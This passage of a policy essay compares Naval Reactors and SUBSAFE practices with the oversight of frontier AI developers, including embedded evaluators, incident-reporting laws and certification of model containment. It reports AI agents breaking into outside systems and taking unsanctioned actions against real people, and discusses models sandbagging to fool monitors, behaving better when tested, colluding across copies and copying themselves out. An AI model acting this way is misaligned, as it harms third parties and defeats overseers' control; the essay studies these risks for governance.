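METR has disagreed with Anthropic on narrower points. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

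A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing but still have to trust METR's judgment about it. NASA's readers were in roughly the same position with NR's classified requirements.

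Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. A project with no rivals could not justify redactions that way, which is a point in favor of monopoly. But it might soon find another justification, since Naval Reactors has no domestic competitor and still classifies a great deal to keep it from foreign navies.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

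Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the company is using it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model doesn't examine.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal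 AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it can't veto publication. This improves on the terms of METR's earlier review. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access and more limited rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began something similar. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their own or their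 successors' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these pilots fall short of that. Apollo seems to share some of the concern. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. The public knows this because Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work. An evaluator without that right might have had to publish an inconclusive report with no explanation.

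### Inspectors who cannot stop the work

Amodei compared resident evaluators with the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its regulator away, while Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

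New funding may ease METR's staffing problem. It reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Still, Naval Reactors had about 70 people watching each of its laboratories in 2003, compared with METR's six at Anthropic.

| Inspectors | Source of their access | Who sees the findings | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR's field offices | NR | NR's director and the site | Yes, on the spot |
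| SUBSAFE's safety office | Navy rules | The Navy | Can withhold a submarine's certificate |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with Anthropic | The public, after narrow redactions | None announced |
| The four groups at OpenAI | Agreements with OpenAI | The public, after redactions and possible delays | None announced |

NR's inspectors can halt an operation but don't normally publish what they find. The evaluators at AI companies can't halt work, but they do normally publish their findings, and publicity can be powerful if customers, investors or legislators react to it. But criticism alone isn't always enough, as INPO found at Peach Bottom.

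AI companies sometimes stop their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how the company paused internal use of a model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. These controls are useful, but the developer decides when conditions are safe enough to resume. At NR the director also makes that decision, so a single owner would share this weakness.

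An evaluator with the power to stop work would also need a standard to apply. SUBSAFE's auditors can compare a weld record with a specification. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at passing the tests. These problems are a good reason not to rely on a certificate, but a weaker reason to deny an evaluator the power to pause work. A shipyard inspector can stop a job that looks dangerous without first proving that the whole submarine is unsafe.

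### What developers must report

Some reporting is now compulsory. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

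California's definition is narrow. It covers stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false police tip meets none of these conditions. The Mythos 5 break-in probably doesn't either, since it injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

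The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, suggests deadlines from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The code also includes serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, with a five-day deadline, so it could cover break-ins that California's law leaves out.

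Under these rules, the reporting deadline depends on when the company learns of an incident, so a developer that searches its transcripts slowly can take months to find a problem and still report it on time. The reports go to officials, and California exempts them from its public records law. The duties may also change. Mowshowitz describes a draft bill, which Anthropic shared with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

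Most of what the public knows comes from voluntary disclosure, some of it surprisingly candid. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists admissions from the August report, including that agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders also uncover some facts. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within about a week, METR published guidance on how outsiders could investigate such cases, and in August it published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration.

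In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published first. It reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which it no longer does by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

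The institute's figure is unusual because it includes the total number of runs. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior in September, but a count of six could mean either that its models behaved well or that it searched poorly. Congress's auditors, by contrast, could pick from NR's complete file of event reports on its training reactors and compare the total with the number of years those reactors had run. Nobody outside the AI companies has a comparable file, so a developer that searches hard and publishes what it finds can look more dangerous than one that does neither.

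## Which practices could carry over to a single AGI project

Several writers have proposed safety rules for a single AGI project, but few of them started from the Navy's practices. The most detailed set is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, where Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes seven features for a project under direct US government control. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create such a project.

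| Proposed feature | Main precedents cited | Nearest Navy practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reports of danger and a channel for dissent | A federal system for urgent intelligence; the NRC's dissent panels | Event reports; written dissent |
| Pauses that any technical worker can start | Toyota's production lines; airline crews | Inspectors' power to stop work |
| A board that can refuse | The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board; the NRC | SUBSAFE's certificate |
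| Separate auditors and risk estimators | Inspectors general | SUBSAFE's audits |
| A division that tracks foreign progress | Defense Department offices | None |
| Research on verifying treaties | US-Soviet work on monitoring nuclear tests | None |
| Limits on automated research | None | None |

Four of the features resemble Navy practices, but neither NR nor SUBSAFE is among their precedents. The proposed board is modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only make recommendations, but it would have more power. Congress would give the AGI board legal power to refuse a large training run or a new internal use of a model, and the most serious decisions would need a supermajority.

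Forethought's plan for an international project is based on Intelsat, the international satellite organization. Companies would build the AI under contract. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions such as deploying a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centers. Forethought proposes the switches mainly to prevent the United States from seizing control, but they could also stop a dangerous model.

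Writers on AI who cite the Navy tend to cite research on its aircraft carriers rather than its reactor program. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists studies of two nuclear-powered carriers among its examples of high-reliability organizations, but the best-known findings of that research concern flight decks, not reactors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends the habits of such organizations, but says that AI developers will need other safety practices as well.

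### Experts who can refuse and colleagues who can object

Technical authority would be easy for an AGI project to create but hard to staff. In the Navy, it depends on experts who can work out the answers to questions such as whether a thin valve wall is still strong enough. An AGI project could give similar warrants for computer security, monitoring, tests of dangerous abilities, and alignment. A security expert would have established requirements to enforce, but an alignment expert would have few agreed requirements on which to refuse a waiver.

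Experts are also harder to identify. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk. A project could start with the fields that already have standards and give the alignment expert the narrower power to refuse when the evidence is too weak. NASA's experience after Columbia suggests that each expert would also need permanent staff to do the analysis.

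Concurrence depends on specialists having time to read what they sign. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a case in which AI makes development 30 times faster. At that speed, the project would do what used to be about 14 months of work in the two weeks between a field office's letters to NR's director. It would have to hire many more reviewers, let AI do the reviewing, or limit the speed of development. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a hard limit on speed. AI reviewers would be cheaper, but they might share the blind spots of the model whose work they review. The project could also reserve human concurrence for a short list of decisions, such as giving a model new permissions.

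An AGI project could improve on NR's treatment of dissent. At NR, engineers have no formal appeal when the director overrules them. The NRC sends a technical dissent to a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, and the dissenter can appeal the panel's decision. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a stand-in to argue the case, so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. Anonymity would matter more at a single AGI project, because an engineer who lost their job there would have no other AGI developer to work for.

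### Training people and collecting small failures

Few people understood reactor engineering when Rickover began, so he had to train people himself. According to Yang, he required each officer and engineer he hired to follow an 854-hour study plan, at 16 hours a week for about a year. The plan included advanced texts in metallurgy, physics and chemistry. Rickover also helped set up a school at Oak Ridge, which took its first students in March 1950 and produced about 100 graduates a year.

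AI has a similar shortage of people who can check the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that there are few qualified auditing organizations, but that enough demand can eventually produce more, as it did for laboratories that test consumer products. An AGI project could copy the Navy's schools, interviews and outside examiners fairly quickly. The curriculum would be harder, because Rickover's students could learn their chemistry from textbooks and an AGI project would have less established material to teach.

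Training engineers well also can't replace giving them the authority to stop a training run. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a component to install, since culture affects which safety actions people consider possible and legitimate but doesn't carry them out.

Event reporting carries over better. A Navy report often depends on someone admitting a mistake, while an AI model's transcript records its actions automatically. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. In 2025 that factor was two in OpenAI's policy, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's, so a hundredfold increase would trigger six, three and two rounds of testing respectively.

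Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the US government's CRITIC system for urgent warnings. In its first year, around 1960, the system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Even with fast reporting, an AGI project would still have to guess which minor failures matter most.

### Boundaries, records and inspectors

A narrow boundary works for SUBSAFE because the Navy can name the hazard and list every part that holds back water. An AGI project can list the parts of its computer systems that limit what the model can do, although nobody can list the parts of a trained model that keep it honest. The project's certificate would therefore cover containment but not the model's intentions. Like SUBSAFE's certificate, which doesn't cover fires, it would leave out some hazards, and it would be much less than a guarantee of safe AI.

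Objective quality evidence would consist of test logs, records of who changed each permission, and a digital fingerprint showing that the tested model is the one in use. AI developers rely more on *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, and finds significant limitations in the alignment community's attempts to write them.

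One weakness is that the writer of an argument selects the evidence. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting of Anthropic's risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." SUBSAFE reduces this problem by specifying the necessary records in advance, so an auditor can see when one is missing. But complete records can still be false, and the fraud at Bradken's foundry lasted 32 years with its paperwork in order. An AGI project could also specify the records for its containment tests in advance, provided that somebody independent repeated a sample of the tests.

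NR's resident inspectors rely on their numbers, their expertise and their power to stop work. But they report to the owner, and inspectors who did the same in a single AGI project would have little protection against a director who was the source of the danger. The project would need a second group of inspectors whose pay and careers depended on someone else, perhaps Congress. Evaluators now working inside AI companies are more independent than NR's inspectors but have no announced power to stop work.

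### Certifying a new model for internal use

To see what SUBSAFE-like rules would involve, suppose a single project is about to train a model and plans to run a thousand copies of it in its own data center to write code and conduct experiments.

*Certified Safe*, a proposal based on how US regulators approve aircraft designs, would require a developer to get authorization before any training run above a certain size. The application would include a timeline, estimates of the model's future abilities, and agreed safety and security measures. One advantage is that the requirements would be settled before anyone has a finished model they are impatient to use.

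Next, the project defines its boundary. The stated purpose is to keep the model within its permissions and to regain control if it gets outside them. The boundary therefore includes the computers that run the model, the single gateway to other networks, the passwords the model receives, the monitor that checks its actions, the storage for its weights, and the shutdown system. The model corresponds to the seawater in SUBSAFE because the boundary has to hold it back, but unlike seawater, it could search for weaknesses in the boundary.

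The expert with technical authority over monitoring requires the monitor to miss no more than 1% of attempts to get around the rules. Testers instruct copies of the model to make 300 such attempts. If the monitor catches all 300, the project can be 95% confident that the monitor meets the requirement, assuming the attempts are independent and typical. If it misses two, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2%, so the monitor fails.

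The program manager can't accept this result, even if the project is late. The expert can order a better monitor or grant a limited waiver, for example by allowing 50 copies to run for 30 days with the gateway closed. The expiry date matters because permanent waivers tend to become precedents, as they did for the space shuttle.

A researcher refuses to concur. She suspects the model deliberately made weak attempts to get past the monitor, so the monitor looked better than it is. She wants human hackers and an older model to try too. Her objection goes into the file, and the official who signs the certificate must hear it even if the expert disagrees with her.

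The safety office then audits the file. Its auditors choose three components and trace each one's history. One is a password for the gateway, and they find that a former contractor's test account still has it. This is an ordinary setup mistake, like the open connection behind Anthropic's three break-ins, and an auditor can find it without a theory of alignment.

Once the staff have fixed these problems, the program manager, the technical expert and the safety office must all agree to the certificate. The equivalent of sea trials might be two weeks in which a few copies do real work while people and monitors review every action. The project would then decide separately whether to allow wider use.

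The certificate would also need to state the level of hacking ability the team had tested the boundary against, much as a submarine has a test depth. If the next model scored higher, the old certificate would not apply to it, even if nobody had changed the gateway or the monitor. Thresher shows the danger, because it took older systems to a new depth. Adding a tool, granting a permission or training the model further would also reopen the boundary, as a shipyard does when it replaces a valve.

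These rules could plausibly have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, but they would do much less to stop a model that stayed within its permissions and quietly gave its users bad research.

### Where AGI differs most from a submarine

Engineers can calculate what pressure a steel hull will withstand, but they have no settled theory of what makes a model safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic suggest that this is still true. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that an AI's safety and intelligence are closely linked. A more capable model may do better on a particular safety test but be more dangerous overall.

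One reply is that the Navy didn't know exactly why Thresher sank either. It found several weaknesses that could each have contributed, and corrected all of them. An AGI project could do the same with weaknesses in its containment. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) similarly examine how methods from critical systems such as aircraft flight control might support AI companies' safety frameworks.

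How much the Navy's practices could help an AGI project depends on whether operational excellence is enough to make AI safe, which is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices by developers and governments can make AI's risks "very small." In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this as a belief that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough. He agrees that safeguards handle most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate." The Navy's practices are forms of operational excellence, so if Mowshowitz is right, a project could follow all of them and still build an AI that nobody can control.

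AI designs also change much faster than reactor designs. Yang notes that the Navy has built at least one small reactor every year since the 1950s, and that for most of that time all of them have been one basic type. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. If certifying a model took three months, the project might replace the model soon afterward.

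Certifying the boundary would help, because the gateway and shutdown system could stay the same from one model to the next. The project could also work more slowly. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following the proposed rules would delay AGI until the science improved. That delay would mean the rules were working as intended, but it would create the same schedule pressure that Portsmouth's managers faced with Thresher.

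Unlike a submarine valve, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better during the test. The Navy has experience with this problem because people also behave differently when watched. NR's inspectors often arrive unannounced, and they read old records as well as watch the work. An AGI project could hide tests among ordinary tasks and keep monitoring the model after certification.

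These methods work in the Navy partly because most sailors are honest. The cheating at Charleston ended when a sailor came forward. A thousand copies of the same model may all be inclined to cheat, so a project couldn't count on one copy to report the rest. It would need evidence from outside the model, such as network records, and should give less weight to the model's own explanations.

The last difference is that an AGI project may not survive the kind of accident the Navy learned most from. The Navy created SUBSAFE because Thresher sank, and it still had the rest of its fleet. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible.

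A single AGI project could partly follow the example of Naval Reactors (NR), which has learned from other owners' accidents and its own minor faults. The AI incidents of 2026 gave developers similar material. A project could also deliberately provoke failures in weaker models, as the Navy tried new reactor designs in prototypes on land. But NR's prototypes were real reactors, while a weaker model may not fail in the same ways as a stronger one. A model might also copy itself elsewhere if containment failed, which a reactor cannot do.

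### What the Navy case adds to the argument over consolidation

The usual reason for wanting a single project is that it would have no rival to race. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a project could set a single threshold for pausing without the risk that a competitor would ignore it. In 2025, Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

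The Navy case gives this argument little support. The Soviet navy had no domestic competitor either, and it still hurried its submarines to sea. Some advocates of a national AI project want it partly to go faster. Situational Awareness' *The Project* predicts that the leading companies will merge under government leadership, and argues that they can't withstand foreign espionage alone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes that the project make safety part of its decisions but balance it against "an imperative for speed" because of China. A project started for the sake of speed would at first be more like the Soviet program than like NR.

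Forethought adds that a US monopoly might prompt China to speed up and make it politically harder for Americans to pause. Leaders can also misjudge the race. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore separate the people who track foreign projects from the people who build the AI.

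Competing companies can slow down too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported one training delay in November 2026. A single delay doesn't show that companies would keep waiting if a rival were about to overtake them.

NR better supports the case for uniform standards, since it could impose its radiation limit on the whole program. A single AGI project could likewise require every team to use the same gateway or report the same failures. But a mistaken rule would also spread to every team, and fewer outsiders would be able to recognize the mistake. Forethought expects a monopoly to leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Separate safety teams inside the project would help, but internal competition can shrink, as it did when one contractor came to operate both of NR's laboratories.

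Another advantage is that NR is responsible for a reactor until its disposal, so it can't pass an awkward design on to someone else. An AI model also needs long-term care, because somebody can copy its weights and run them again years after the developer retires it. A permanent public owner is more likely than a young company to still be guarding the weights in 30 years. But NR's practice of keeping experts for decades would help less if the most dangerous decisions all came within two or three years.

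Secrecy is harder to defend. An article in Lawfare argues that secret, centralized AGI development would increase public suspicion and concentrate power in a few hands. NR has classified most of its technical work and still run its reactors well, but the secrecy kept outsiders from counting its small failures. An AGI project would have strong reasons to hide its methods from thieves and foreign governments, and it could use the same reasons to hide embarrassing mistakes.

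The Navy case offers the least guidance on how to keep a project's power in check. NR has needed money from Congress every year, ships from the Navy and permission to enter foreign ports. A sufficiently capable AI might help its owner escape such checks, which a reactor can't do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. In its analysis of a single Western project, Forethought also asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. NR's long obedience to Congress doesn't answer that question, because NR has never had that kind of power.

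Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, makes a related comparison with nuclear weapons, which the US president alone can order the military to launch. She thinks the analogy is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility, and she applies the warning to the heads of today's AI companies. The danger therefore exists even without a monopoly, but today's companies still have rivals who can criticize their models and hire their dissenters.

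Rivals can also push each other toward safety. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. Still, a monopoly would have no rivals to put this pressure on it. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, though it thinks how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are.

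### What a regulator could require of several developers

Most of the practices don't need a single owner. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require every frontier developer to publish regular risk reports, hire at least one independent evaluator, and protect its systems from threats inside and outside the company. RAND, a research organization, describes three ways to bind several companies to security requirements: standards that the government enforces, government authorization for developers who supply federal agencies, and an industry group that certifies its members. The industry group would resemble the nuclear utilities' INPO.

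The power to refuse needs a legal basis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework in which a federal center must evaluate each frontier model before release but can't block the release. If the center misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. The institute also notes that the government could do the assessments itself because there are only about five leading developers. At NR's 2003 level of about 70 people for each laboratory, resident inspection of all five would take about 350 people.

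ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy group's blueprint, says the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. SUBSAFE combines a written standard with an office that can refuse. Without a standard, a developer who is refused can't know what to fix. Rules about release would also come too late for the model in the earlier example, because a thousand copies could make it dangerous before any customer saw it.

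| Practice | How several developers could adopt it | What one owner would add |
|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | A law requires each to appoint experts who can refuse waivers | The same interpretation everywhere |
| Concurrence and dissent | Each adopts the rules; a law protects dissenters | Little |
| Selection and training | A shared body accredits courses and examiners | One school and longer careers |
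| Event reports | A law requires them; a shared body circulates lessons | Full technical details without fear of helping a rival |
| Certified boundary | A regulator certifies each system to a common standard | Fewer designs to certify |
| Objective quality evidence | A law specifies the records, and outsiders repeat some tests | Little |
| Resident inspectors | The government stations them at each company | Easier access, but less independence |

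The clearest advantages of a single owner would be in sharing secrets and in pausing. A company may hesitate to tell competitors how its containment failed, because the details could reveal how its model works. It may also refuse to pause unless they do. Forethought suggests that several projects could instead be required to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. That body could stop all of them at once, but only if a government had first given it the power. The director of a single project could order a pause immediately, but could just as easily decide against one.
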